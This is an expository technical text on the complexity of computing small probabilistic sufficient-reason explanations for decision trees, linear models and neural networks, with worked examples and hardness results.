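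Each network classified images as one of two handwritten digits. Strict explanations averaged 19 to 30 pixels, depending on the pair of digits, and deletion reduced them to between 9 and 13 at a threshold of 0.99. Deletion took 28 to 345 seconds per image on average, and 11 of the 100 runs for the pair 0 and 8 timed out. Sampling is therefore the practical choice for most models, unless a threshold near 1 justifies the wait.

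### Several explanations for one decision

A single instance can have many subset-minimal explanations, and two of them may share no features. In the four-feature example, at δ = 3/4, deletion returns {3, 4} if it tests the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. It returns {1, 2} in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, and {2, 4} in the order 4, 3, 2, 1.

The same thing happens with trained models. In a second set of runs, Izza and colleagues started from every feature that appears in at least one strict explanation and ordered them by the share of strict explanations they appear in. For the networks, the resulting explanations were usually about as short as before, but were not made up of the same pixels.

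A person who receives only one of these sets can easily misinterpret it. Suppose the explanation is {1, 2}, and the person changes both features hoping for a different decision. The instance (1, 1, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which is still in class 1. The explanation means only that these two values make the decision likely, not that the decision depends on them.

The order also gives the provider some control over which features the explanation mentions. If a lender's program tests the applicant's postcode first, it drops the postcode whenever the other features reach δ, even if the postcode appears in many other minimal explanations. Researchers have studied how to decide whether a possibly sensitive feature occurs in *any* explanation, which Izza and colleagues describe as hard in general but manageable for some kinds of model.

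The provider should therefore tell the user that the explanation may be one of several, and that a feature's absence from it doesn't mean the model ignored that feature. The provider should also say how it chose the order. If a run takes a hundredth of a second, the provider can try a hundred orders and show the different sets it finds, or report how often each feature appears. For the four-feature example, a complete answer at δ = 3/4 would list all three pairs and add that features 2 and 4 each appear in two of them, and features 1 and 3 each appear in one.

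## Finding the smallest set, and how hard that is

Deletion stops when removing any single remaining feature would break δ-sufficiency, but a smaller δ-sufficient set may still exist, either inside the remaining set or among the discarded features. Finding the smallest δ-sufficient reason is difficult because the number of candidates doubles with each additional feature, and checking a candidate requires determining whether enough of its completions keep the prediction.

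Each difficulty has its own complexity class. NP contains the yes/no problems for which a fast program can confirm a proposed solution, even if finding one takes a long time. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. If checking a set of features were fast, searching for a small one would be an NP problem. But for a general classifier, the check is one of the hard counting questions in the class PP. Combining the two gives the class NP^PP, which contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could answer any PP question in a single step.

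### The exact problem for general classifiers

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a logical circuit has a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features is NP^PP-complete. This means the problem is in the class NP^PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Planning under uncertainty is also NP^PP-complete. Izza and colleagues consider NP^PP-complete problems "all but certain to fall beyond the reach of modern automated reasoners".

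It is easy to show that the problem belongs to the class, because an algorithm can guess a set and then check it with one PP query. To show that the problem is also hard for the class, Wäldchen and colleagues start from E-Maj-Sat, a known complete problem. Given a formula and a number k, the task in E-Maj-Sat is to decide whether some choice of values for the first k variables makes the formula true for more than half of all assignments to the rest. This resembles the search for an explanation but differs in three ways, each of which the proof has to remove.

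In E-Maj-Sat, one may set each of the k variables to 0 or 1. An explanation can only keep the value that the instance has or leave it to chance. The proof therefore gives each variable two copies, one with the value 0 in the instance and one with the value 1. Keeping the first copy stands for choosing 0, and keeping the second stands for choosing 1. The copies may disagree in a random completion, and in that case a coin toss decides the output. Let q be the probability that all the copies agree, and p the probability that the formula is true when they do. The precision is then

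1/2 + (p − 1/2) × q

The precision is above 1/2 exactly when p is. For example, if k = 3 and the explanation keeps one copy of each variable, q is 1/8, and p = 0.6 gives a precision of 0.5125. If the explanation keeps both copies of a variable, they are certain to disagree, so the precision is exactly 1/2.

E-Maj-Sat also specifies which variables to set, whereas an explanation may keep any features up to the size limit. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore add one condition for each feature that the explanation is supposed to set. Each condition holds with probability 3/4 unless the explanation keeps a feature to satisfy it. Leaving three conditions without such a feature would limit the precision to at most 27/64, which is below 1/2, so at most two of the permitted features can be used elsewhere. To make those two useless, they replace every other variable with the parity of three coin tosses,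 which stays random when two of the tosses are fixed.

The remaining difference is the threshold, which is "more than 1/2" in one problem and "at least δ" in the other. Adding random features can shift the threshold, as in the hardness proof for checking a single set.

### Approximating the smallest size

Most users would be satisfied with a set that is nearly the smallest, but Wäldchen and colleagues proved that even a very rough approximation is hard to compute. Returning all d features gives a set within a factor of d of the smallest nonempty one. For any δ and α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP. The result holds even if the algorithm only has to distinguish precisions separated by a gap, the relaxation that made checking easy.

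With d = 1,000, the excluded factor is 32 for α = 0.5, 501 for α = 0.1 and 933 for α = 0.01. If the smallest explanation has two features, a guarantee of coming within a factor of 501 would allow an answer with all 1,000, so the theorem rules out even guarantees that would be almost useless. But it concerns the worst case as d grows, so it doesn't rule out a program that does well on a particular family of models with 1,000 features.

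The proof turns a SAT formula into a classifier whose smallest explanation is either small or very large. For a formula with 20 variables and δ = 0.95, it replaces each variable with an "and" of nine new features, all of which are 1 in the instance. Keeping all nine fixed sets the variable to 1, while freeing them sets it to 0 with probability 511/512. Choosing which groups to keep is therefore almost the same as choosing values for the variables. The classifier also outputs class 1 if a million further features are all 1, as they are in the instance.

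- If some assignment satisfies the formula, the explanation can keep the groups that this assignment sets to 1. That takes at most 180 features and gives a precision of at least 1 − 20/512, or 96%.
- If no assignment does, only the alternative can produce class 1. Freeing just one of its million features lowers the precision to 50%, so the explanation must keep them all.

A method that always came within a factor of 5,000 would return at most 900,000 features in the first case and at least a million in the second, so we could use it to determine whether the formula has a solution. A computer can easily try every assignment to 20 variables, but the construction works for formulas of any size.

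Wäldchen and colleagues point out that neural networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent these hard cases, so limiting depth or weights is not enough to avoid them. However, the proof relies on groups of features that are sometimes better left free, depending on which other features the explanation keeps. Linear models have no such interactions, and an efficient method exists for them.

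### Minimum sets for decision trees

Counting is fast for a decision tree, which removes the PP part of the difficulty and puts the problem in NP. Choosing among the subsets is still hard. Barceló and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum strict sufficient reason for every tree. Arenas and colleagues extended this result to every fixed δ between 0 and 1.

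Their proof reduces the strict problem, which requires a precision of 1, to the problem with a lower threshold δ. Suppose δ = 0.4. They build a tree of coin tosses that reaches a "true" leaf about 40% of the time, and attach a copy of the original tree to each of those leaves. The precision in the new tree is about 40% of the precision in the original tree, so it reaches 0.4 only if the original precision is 1.

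A tree of fair coin tosses cannot produce exactly 40%. With five features, the closest it can get from below is 12 of 32 inputs, or 37.5%. Using more features makes the shortfall tiny, and a separate chain of tests adds just enough to cover it. An explanation might also keep some of the coin features to raise its precision. To prevent this, the instance has the less favorable value for each of them.

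The same obstacle applies to monotone trees at δ = 1, because the proof by Barceló and colleagues uses only monotone trees. In 2022, Arenas and colleagues left open whether minimum sets for these trees are hard to find at every other fixed δ.

### Subset-minimal sets and the clique problem

At δ = 1, deletion finds a subset-minimal set for a tree in polynomial time. Izza and colleagues conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for general δ. Arenas and colleagues confirmed this, assuming P ≠ NP, with the theorem mentioned in the previous section. Their proof lets δ vary with the tree, and they left open whether the problem is also hard for a single fixed δ, such as 0.95.

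The proof shows that finding a group of features to drop together can be as hard as finding a clique, which is a set of k points in a network that are all linked to one another. Each point becomes a feature with the value 1. The tree picks one of many small conditions by tossing coins and then tests it, so the precision is the expected share of conditions that hold. For k = 3, the conditions are as follows:

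- For each point x with n links, there are n − 1 copies of "x is 0".
- For each point y linked to x, there is one condition "x is 1 or y is 0".
- For each pair of points without a link, there are many copies of "x is 1 or y is 1".

Dropping a feature turns its value into a coin toss, which helps with the first kind of condition and hurts with the others. Dropping x alone gains (n − 1)/2 conditions on average and loses n/2. If a linked point is also free, the condition that connects x to it loses only 1/4 instead of 1/2. The totals are:

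| Features dropped together | Change in the expected number of conditions that hold |
|---|---|
| One | −1/2 |
| Two linked points | −1/2 |
| Three points all linked to one another | 0 |
| Any group with an unlinked pair | A loss |

The precision returns to its original level only if the program drops a whole triangle at once, so testing features one or two at a time would never find it. A program can try every group of three, but the same construction works for any odd k, and the number of possible groups grows rapidly with k. One more construction embeds this problem in a larger tree, where any algorithm that returns a subset-minimal set also determines whether such a group exists.

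### Approximation for decision trees

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, showed that the smallest set is almost as hard to approximate for trees as for circuits. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish two cases for a tree with n features. In one, some set of at most n^ε features has a precision of at least 1 − ε. In the other, no set of fewer than n − n^ε features reaches a precision of ε. For n = 1,024 and ε = 0.1, this means distinguishing an instance where two features give a precision of 90% from one where no set of fewer than 1,022 features gives even 10%. As before, the theorem is about growing n, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the gap.

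This result assumes that no algorithm solves SAT in quasi-polynomial time. A quasi-polynomial running time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm for SAT could exist even if a polynomial one did not.

The proof for circuits doesn't work for trees, because it is easy to tell whether a tree ever outputs 1. Kozachinskiy starts instead from a puzzle in which each condition lists a few variables and holds if exactly one of them is 1. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles whose conditions can all hold at once from puzzles where at most half can. The tree picks a condition at random and tests its features, all of which are 1 in the instance. Leaving a feature free stands for setting its variable to 1. The test outputs 1 with probability 3/4 if a helper feature and exactly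 one listed feature are free, and with probability at most 5/8 otherwise.

This makes only a small difference to the precision of the whole tree. Kozachinskiy enlarges this difference by running many copies of the tree on separate features and outputting 1 if enough of the copies output 1. The copies make the combined tree quasi-polynomially large, so the proof needs the stronger assumption. Kozachinskiy later joined Arenas and colleagues for the 2025 journal version of their paper, which adds inapproximability results of this kind.

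| Model | Task with no polynomial-time algorithm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and neural networks | Find a minimum set, for any fixed δ below 1 | P ≠ NP |
| Circuits and neural networks | Come within a factor of d^(1−α) of the minimum | P ≠ NP |
| Decision trees | Find a minimum set, for any fixed δ | P ≠ NP |
| Decision trees | Find a subset-minimal set, when δ is part of the input | P ≠ NP |
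| Decision trees | Distinguish very short explanations from very long ones | SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm |

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that even a restricted form of SAT needs exponential time. The machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), does not refute P ≠ NP or the assumption that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm.

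### Trees whose branches share few features

Arenas and colleagues also showed that a minimum set is easy to find when a tree's *split number* is small. The split number is the largest number of features, over all nodes, that the tree tests both in the part starting at a node and outside it. In the three-feature tree from the previous section, which is positive unless exactly two features are 1, both sides of the root have to test the same two features, so the split number is 2. A large tree can still have a small split number if it tests only financial features on one side of the root and only medical ones on the other.

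For any fixed limit on the split number, their algorithm finds a minimum set in polynomial time. It works upward from the leaves. At each node, it considers every possible number of kept features and every choice of which shared features to keep. For each combination, it stores the highest precision that the part of the tree below can reach. It then combines the results of the two children:

- If the explanation keeps the node's feature, the algorithm takes the result of the child that the instance's value leads to.
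- If the feature is free, it averages the two results, after trying every way to divide the permitted features between the two sides.

Shared features are the only complication, because both sides must make the same choice about them. A tree with 1,000 nodes, a split number of 3 and a limit of ten kept features needs at most 1,000 × 11 × 2^3 = 88,000 stored values. With a split number of 20, the same formula gives 11.5 billion. Trained trees can easily have large split numbers, because a learning algorithm can test an informative feature in many branches.

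### Using a solver

Another approach is to translate the problem into logic and give it to a SAT solver, a program that often solves large formulas quickly even though the task is hard in the worst case. Arenas and colleagues use one variable for each feature to record whether that feature is in the explanation, and add clauses that limit how many features the explanation can include.

For δ = 1, the formula only needs another variable for each node, which records whether some completion reaches it, and a constraint that no completion reaches a leaf of the wrong class. For lower δ, the formula must also count completions. If the kept features don't rule out a leaf, 2^j completions reach it, where j is the number of free features that its path does not test. (The paper's outline uses the free features that the path *does* test, which gives the wrong count.) The formula adds these numbers in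 binary and compares the total with the threshold.

The arithmetic takes a lot of computing time. Arenas and colleagues trained small decision trees to tell tall rectangles from wide ones in images of 5 by 5 pixels. The table shows averages over three images for a tree with 50 leaves, measured on a 2020 laptop.

| δ | Pixels in the smallest explanation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
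| 0.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 26.6 |
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 33.1 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.04 |

Lowering δ from 1 to 0.95 shortened the explanation by less than one pixel on average and took about 750 times as long. The strict encoding also worked on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, taking 2.6 seconds on average for images of the digit 1 and a tree with 500 leaves. The base-rate trap also appeared in the rectangle experiment for trees with 20 or 30 leaves, where the smallest explanation at δ = 0.6 was empty.

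Izza and colleagues used an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with other kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic on whole numbers. Their encoding follows the earlier leaf-by-leaf count. Each feature contributes one factor to a leaf's product if the explanation keeps it and another if it is free, and the solver determines which features to free. The total for the leaves that predict the class being explained must be at least δ times the total for all leaves. Because multiplying unknown numbers is difficult for solvers, Izza and colleagues also give a larger encoding that needs only addition. In the comparison with deletion, this solver took up to 18 seconds on average.

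The encoding can fix only the features tested on the instance's path through the tree. This makes the search much smaller, but it can miss the smallest set. Suppose M(x) = (x1 and x2) or x3, and the tree tests x3 only if x1 and x2 don't settle the result. The instance (1, 1, 1) follows a path that tests only features 1 and 2. Either of these alone has a precision of 3/4, so at δ = 0.9 the encoding returns both, even though feature 3 alone would be enough, with a precision of 1.

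### Greedy search

*Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization* (Bounia and Koriche, 2023) studies fast methods that choose one feature at a time. It measures exceptions as a share of all inputs. That share is misleading as a threshold, as the previous section showed, but it is a sound way to compare sets of the same size. Fixing any k yes/no features leaves 1/2^k of all inputs as completions, so among sets of k features, the one with the fewest exceptions has the highest precision.

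This measure has diminishing returns, a property called supermodularity. An exception disappears as soon as one kept feature contradicts it, so a feature added later has fewer exceptions left to remove. Bounia and Koriche examined greedy ascent, which starts with no features and keeps adding the most useful one, and greedy descent, which starts with all of them and keeps removing the least useful one. The guarantees for both depend on how sharply the returns diminish. In experiments on decision trees, these methods were an efficient alternative to a constraint solver.

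Greedy ascent can succeed where deletion fails. In the previous section's 11-feature model, deletion kept every feature, but ascent picks feature 11 first and stops. Ascent has trouble when features are useful only in combination. If the class is 1 exactly when x1 = x2, keeping feature 1 alone halves the number of exceptions among all inputs, but so does keeping any irrelevant feature, so ascent ranks them equally.

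The general theory of diminishing returns gives little protection here. It guarantees only that ascent achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in exceptions. Suppose the base rate is 50% and the best four features have a precision of 95%. They reduce the exceptions from 50% of all inputs to 0.3%. Under the guarantee, ascent could still leave exceptions in 18.6% of all inputs, but any four features leave at most 6.25%, because only that share of inputs agrees with them. A user should therefore judge the result by its measured precision.

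### A guarantee relative to the average

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) presents an algorithm that only needs to query the model. It relies on a decision tree that approximates the model. The full tree may be far too large to build, so the algorithm builds only the branch the instance follows and uses the features on that branch as the explanation.

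The hardness theorems don't rule this out, because the guarantee is different. As Arenas and colleagues describe it, the algorithm succeeds with a certain probability, and its explanations are small compared with the *average* size of δ-sufficient reasons for the model. They need not be close to the smallest one for the instance being explained. Suppose most of a lender's decisions need 40 features to explain, but one applicant's refusal needs only two. A 40-feature explanation would still be short by the standard of the average, but of little use to that applicant. The guarantee is therefore more useful for explaining many typical decisions than for explaining an unusual one.

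### When some part of the problem is small

Parameterized complexity is the study of how hard a problem remains when some quantity in it is small. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) applied it to explanation problems for several kinds of model. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) extended positive results for strict explanations to δ below 1 for decision trees, decision lists (if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first match decides) and decision sets (rules without an order).

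For decision trees, the difficulty depends on k, the number of leaves in the class with fewer leaves. A loan model with 200 leaves for approval and three for refusal has k = 3. For decision lists and decision sets, the difficulty depends on the number of rules. If k or the number of rules is fixed, the time to find a minimum set of features grows only polynomially with the total number of features.

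The reason is that many features become interchangeable. Each of the k paths can require a feature to be 1, require it to be 0, or not test it, so there are at most 3^k types of feature. The precision depends only on how many features of each type and value are kept. Ordyniak and colleagues also show that at least one smallest explanation treats nearly all types uniformly, which leaves few combinations to try.

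"Few" here refers only to growth with the number of features. The bound on the running time for trees contains the factor 4^(3^k), which for k = 3 is already about 1.8 × 10^16, the number of subsets of 54 features. For a model with fewer features, trying every subset would then be faster than the bound guarantees. The result matters mainly because it proves that the number of features is not what makes the problem hard. Ordyniak and colleagues leave open whether a much faster algorithm exists, and whether the result extends to decision diagrams and ensembles of trees.

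For trees, a minimum set can also be found in polynomial time if its size is at most a fixed constant, although the exponent grows with that constant. According to Arenas and colleagues, the problem is W[2]-hard for this parameter, so an algorithm without such a growing exponent probably doesn't exist.

### Choosing a method

For a decision tree, running deletion first makes sense because it is fast and usually comes close to the minimum. A program can then check whether a smaller set exists. If deletion returns five of 50 yes/no features, there are 251,176 smaller sets to check. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, measuring them all takes about 13 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can manage. If none of them reaches δ, the five-feature explanation is a minimum.

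With 1,000 features, there are 41 billion sets of four, so this check is impractical. The split-number algorithm is then the best choice if the branches share few features, and a solver is best if they share many. A user who needs a true minimum should make sure the solver considers features outside the instance's path.

For random forests and neural networks, computing the exact precision of even one set is usually infeasible. The practical choice is to run deletion and greedy ascent using precisions estimated from samples, keep the shorter result, and estimate its precision again on fresh samples. The provider can then say that the explanation is short, but not that it is the shortest possible.

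Removing the last feature is often not worth much time. Wäldchen and colleagues note that a slight change in δ can replace the smallest set with one that shares no features with it. If a set of four features and a set of five have similar precision, the better explanation may be the one whose features the applicant can understand or verify.

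## Linear models: an efficient method

For decision trees and neural networks, even a rough approximation of the smallest explanation can be hard to find. Linear models are easier because a program can rank their features once and then only has to decide how many to keep. Subercaseaux and colleagues used this to build a method that efficiently finds a smallest explanation for a probability threshold close to the one requested. No class of models previously had such a method.

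### Scoring the features

A linear model gives each feature i a weight w_i and returns class 1 if the weights of the features that are 1 add up to at least a threshold t. The *score* of a feature depends on its weight, its value in the instance x and the decision M(x):

s_i = w_i × (2x_i − 1) × (2M(x) − 1)

Each bracket is either 1 or −1. The first is −1 if the feature is 0, and the second is −1 if the decision is class 0. The score is positive if the feature's value supports the decision and negative if it counts against it. Suppose a steady job has a weight of 2 in a loan model where class 1 is approval. The feature's score is 2 for an approved applicant with a steady job. It is −2 for a refused applicant with a steady job, because the job counted against refusal, and 2 for a refused applicant without one.

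If a feature *flips*, meaning that it takes the opposite value, the total moves by the feature's score s_i toward the other class (or away from it, if s_i is negative). The *margin* is the distance between the instance's total and the threshold. For an instance in class 1, a completion keeps the class exactly when the scores of its flipped features add up to no more than the margin. For class 0, they must add up to less than the margin.

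### Why the highest scores make the best set

Under uniform completion, a fair coin toss decides whether each free feature flips. Suppose an explanation keeps a feature with a score of 2 and leaves one with a score of 3 free. If we swap them, the toss that could reduce the decision's margin by 3 points can now reduce it by only 2, and nothing else changes. Any sequence of tosses that preserved the class before the swap still preserves it, so the precision cannot fall.

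Repeated swaps turn any set of k features into the k features with the highest scores, so no other set of that size can have a higher precision. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove this by checking the four possible combinations of values for the two swapped features.

The precision never falls as the program adds features in order of their scores, although in general adding a feature can lower it. A feature with a positive score cannot lower the precision, and once only features with negative scores are left, the precision is already 1, because flipping any of them would only strengthen the decision.

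The smallest δ-sufficient reason is therefore the shortest list of top-ranked features that fixes the decision with probability at least δ. With 500 features, this leaves 501 candidates instead of 2^500.

### A five-feature example

Subercaseaux and colleagues illustrate the ranking with the weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a threshold of 5 and the instance x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the instance is in class 1 with a margin of 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Feature 3 has a negative weight but a positive score, because changing its value from 0 to 1 would lower the total by 3.

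| Features kept | Score of the feature just added | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 1/4 |
| {1} | 5 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 7/8 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | −1 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | −1 | 1 |

For {1, 3}, the free features have scores of −1, 2 and −1. The sum of the flipped scores exceeds the margin only if feature 4 alone flips, which happens in one of the eight completions.

The smallest explanation is {1} for δ = 0.5, {1, 3} for δ = 0.8 and {1, 3, 4} for δ = 0.95. Checking all ten pairs confirms that {1, 3} has the highest precision. The next best pair, {1, 4}, has a precision of 5/8, and the worst, {2, 5}, has 1/8. The pair {1, 2} reaches 3/8, less than feature 1 alone, because the value of feature 2 counts against the decision.

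At δ = 1, the program keeps features from the top of the ranking until the positive scores of the remaining ones add up to no more than the margin, without measuring any probabilities. In the example, after the program keeps features 1 and 3, feature 4's score of 2 is still more than the margin of 1, so the program must keep it too. Barceló and colleagues had already proved that this strict version works. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) extends it to linear classifiers that may decline to decide when the total is between two thresholds. Sorting the features takes most of the time, so the method is fast even with very many features.

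### Allowing a tolerance on δ

When δ is below 1, the program must compare a set's precision with δ, and exact precision is hard to compute for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that this makes even the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason hard to find, since a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every counting problem in #P. Even deciding whether the empty set is enough is hard, because that requires comparing the base rate with δ.

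If the weights are small whole numbers, the table method described earlier computes precisions exactly and, combined with the ranking, finds a true minimum. For other weights, Subercaseaux and colleagues allow a tolerance ε in the threshold δ. A *(δ, ε)-minimum sufficient reason* is a minimum δ*-sufficient reason for some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε.

This definition has two uses, which differ in where the range of thresholds lies:

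- **A customer who wants a short explanation** can use thresholds from δ − ε to δ. The explanation is then never larger than the smallest δ-sufficient reason, but its precision may be as low as δ − ε.
- **A lender that must not overstate the precision** can use thresholds from δ to δ + ε. The explanation then always reaches δ, but it may be larger than the smallest one that does, sometimes by a large factor.

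In the five-feature example with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the customer's thresholds run from 0.8 to 0.9. Thresholds up to 0.875 give {1, 3}, whose probability is slightly below 0.9, and higher ones give {1, 3, 4}. The lender's thresholds run from 0.9 to 1, and all of them give {1, 3, 4}.

The efficient method for linear models relies on the ranking of features as well as the tolerance. The tolerance alone is not enough for decision trees, where Kozachinskiy's theorem implies that finding a (δ, ε)-minimum sufficient reason is still hard, assuming that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm.

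### The search

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a threshold δ* at random, with all values between δ − ε and δ + ε equally likely.
2. Calculate the scores and sort the features from highest to lowest.
3. Find the smallest k for which the top k features have an estimated precision of at least δ*. To do this, test the middle of the range of possible sizes on random completions. If the estimate reaches δ*, continue with the sizes up to and including the one tested, and otherwise with the larger ones.
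4. Return the top k features, together with δ*.

Step 3 is a binary search, which works because the precision never falls as features are added in ranked order. In the five-feature example with δ* = 0.8, the search first tests size 2. The precision is 7/8, so the answer is at most 2. It then tests size 1, where the precision is only 1/2, so it returns {1, 3}. With 500 features, about nine tests are enough.

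### Why the threshold is random

If a set's precision is almost exactly equal to the threshold, sampling cannot determine whether the set reaches it. The precision depends on the model and the instance, which the user cannot change, but the algorithm can move the threshold.

Let τ = εγ / log₂ d, where d is the number of features and γ sets the permitted risk of failure. The possible thresholds cover a range of length 2ε. The ones within τ of a given set's precision cover at most 2τ, so the chance of drawing one of them is at most

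2τ / 2ε = γ / log₂ d

The algorithm also takes enough samples to make each estimate accurate to within τ, except with probability γ / log₂ d. An estimate that accurate gives the correct comparison if the threshold is at least τ away from the precision. The search makes about log₂ d comparisons, so adding up the failure probabilities suggests a total of about 2γ. The published proof gives a more conservative bound of 3γ.

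This reasoning holds for a set chosen before the threshold, but the sets that the search tests depend on the threshold. A successful search normally tests the two sizes whose precisions lie on either side of δ*, and these are the most likely to be too close to it. The proof does not fully account for this. In the earlier model with one heavy feature and a million light ones, with δ = 0.6, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each extra feature raises the precision by only about 0.0004, and τ is about 0.00005. The random threshold therefore falls within τ of a tested set's precision about a quarter of the time, while the proof bounds this probability at 2%.

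A wrong comparison in such a close case does little harm. If the estimates are accurate to within τ, the final set has a precision of at least δ* − τ, though it may not be the exact minimum for the threshold drawn.

### What the method costs

Subercaseaux and colleagues give a running time of roughly d / (ε²γ²), ignoring logarithmic factors. It grows almost in proportion to the number of features, but halving either ε or γ makes it about four times as long. The number of samples for each test is

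M = (log₂ d)² / (2ε²γ²) × ln(2 log₂ d / γ)

For d = 500, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this comes to about 300 million samples per test. Nine tests need 2.7 billion samples, and adding up 500 weights per sample takes more than a trillion additions. To reduce the total risk from 3γ to γ, the proof replaces γ with γ/3, which requires about ten times as many samples. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "already computationally expensive" with these settings, and list reducing the computation as future work.

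Most of this computation goes into finding the exact minimum for the threshold drawn. The customer and the lender can both get what they need with much less. The customer's program can fix the threshold at δ − ε/2 and make every estimate accurate to within ε/2. The chosen set passes the test, so its precision is at least δ − ε. The best set with one feature fewer fails, so its precision is below δ, and every δ-sufficient reason is therefore at least as large as the chosen set. The lender's program can fix the threshold at δ + ε/2, which guarantees a precision of at least δ by the same argument.

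By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,500 samples per test are enough to keep the error in all nine tests to at most 0.05, with a total risk of 1% that any test exceeds it. That makes about 13,500 samples, or fewer than seven million additions, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The resulting set may include a feature that adds nothing to its precision, but it still satisfies the size limit in the customer's case and the precision requirement in the lender's.

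### Features with unequal probabilities

The swap argument assumes that the two features are equally likely to flip. When they aren't, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose a model has weights of 3 and 2 and a threshold of 5, so it predicts class 1 only when both features are 1, as they are in the instance. Feature 1 is 1 for 99% of people and feature 2 for 50%, independently. Feature 1 has the higher score, but keeping it helps little because it would almost certainly be 1 anyway. Keeping feature 1 gives a precision of only 50%, while keeping feature 2 gives 99%.

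The ranking also holds whenever all features have the same probability of differing from the instance. Subercaseaux and colleagues instead remark that it holds whenever all features have the same probability of being 1, which is true if the instance's values are all 1 or all 0 but can fail if they are mixed. Take the weights (10, −11), a threshold of 10 and the instance (1, 0), and let each feature be 1 with probability 0.1. The scores are 10 and 11, so the ranking puts feature 2 first. But keeping feature 2 gives a precision of only 0.1, because feature 1 is usually 0, whereas keeping feature 1 gives 0.9.

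The local distributions that Koriche and colleagues use meet this condition, because every free feature keeps the instance's value with the same probability, so the ranking and the search work without changes. If that probability is 88%, the precision in the five-feature example rises from 0.70 to 0.80, 0.91 and then 1 as the program adds features 1, 3 and 4.

For unequal probabilities, Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists, and expect that it would need new techniques. An older result on a different problem gives a partial answer. De (2017), in *Boolean function analysis meets stochastic optimization*, studied how to pack a bag with the most valuable items when their sizes are random and the bag may overflow with a small probability. Explaining a linear model can be put in this form:

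- Packing an item means leaving a helpful feature free. Harmful features can all be left free from the start.
- The item's size is the feature's score if the feature flips, and 0 if it doesn't.
- The capacity of the bag is the margin, adjusted for the harmful features.
- The permitted probability of overflow is 1 − δ.

Packing as many items as possible then gives the smallest explanation. De's algorithm packs at least as many as the best solution and exceeds the permitted probability by at most ε, which is what the customer needs. It takes polynomial time if ε is fixed and no feature is too close to certain. But the polynomial's exponent grows roughly as 1/(αε²), where α is the smallest probability of any feature value. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 1,000, so the result is useful only as a proof that such an algorithm exists.

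### Features with more than two values

The method also requires yes/no features. When a feature has many values, changing it can weaken the decision by different amounts, so a single score cannot describe its effect. At δ = 1 only the worst case matters, and Izza and Marques-Silva describe how to rank the features of a naive Bayes classifier by the most that changing each one could weaken the decision. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, go further with additive models, which replace each weight with a function of the feature's value. If each feature has a small, fixed set of possible values, a minimum strict explanation takes polynomial time to find, even when the functions are neural networks. If the functions are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, this also holds for continuous features.

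Ranking features by their largest possible loss works poorly when δ is below 1. Suppose the margin is 2. Feature A has ten equally likely values, one of which lowers the margin by 5 while the others leave it unchanged. Feature B has two equally likely values, one of which lowers the margin by 3. The ranking puts A first, but keeping A gives a precision of 50% and keeping B gives 90%. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore use deletion in this case, which doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

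In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues still described the method of Subercaseaux and colleagues as the main positive result on finding small probabilistic explanations. For yes/no features with unequal probabilities, the practical alternative is to delete features and estimate the precision of the remaining set by sampling. For a linear model with independent features and accurate enough estimates, the result is subset-minimal, though a different explanation may be smaller.

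## Explaining neural networks and other black boxes

The method for linear models is efficient because it can use a single ranking of the features for explanations of every size. Neural networks generally have no such ranking, since the value of keeping one pixel depends on which others the explanation keeps. Exact counting and exact search are also infeasible for large networks, and users of a remote service can only send inputs and read the answers. Researchers therefore use other methods to find short explanations, with weaker guarantees.

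### Replacing the set with a mask

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat an explanation as a kind of lossy compression. The kept features are the compressed input, and the error is the change in the model's score when random values fill in the rest. Let Φ(x) be the score, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to a class, and let y be a random completion of the set S. The *distortion* of S is

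D(S) = average of ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²

If the model outputs only 0 or 1, every exception contributes 1/2 and every other completion contributes 0, so D(S) = (1 − precision)/2. A precision of 95%, for example, gives a distortion of 0.025. Finding the smallest set whose distortion stays within a given limit is then the same NP^PP-complete problem as before.

To get around this, Macdonald and colleagues replace the set with a *mask*, which gives each feature i a value s_i between 0 and 1. The network receives a blend of the original value x_i and a random value n_i:

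y_i = s_i x_i + (1 − s_i) n_i

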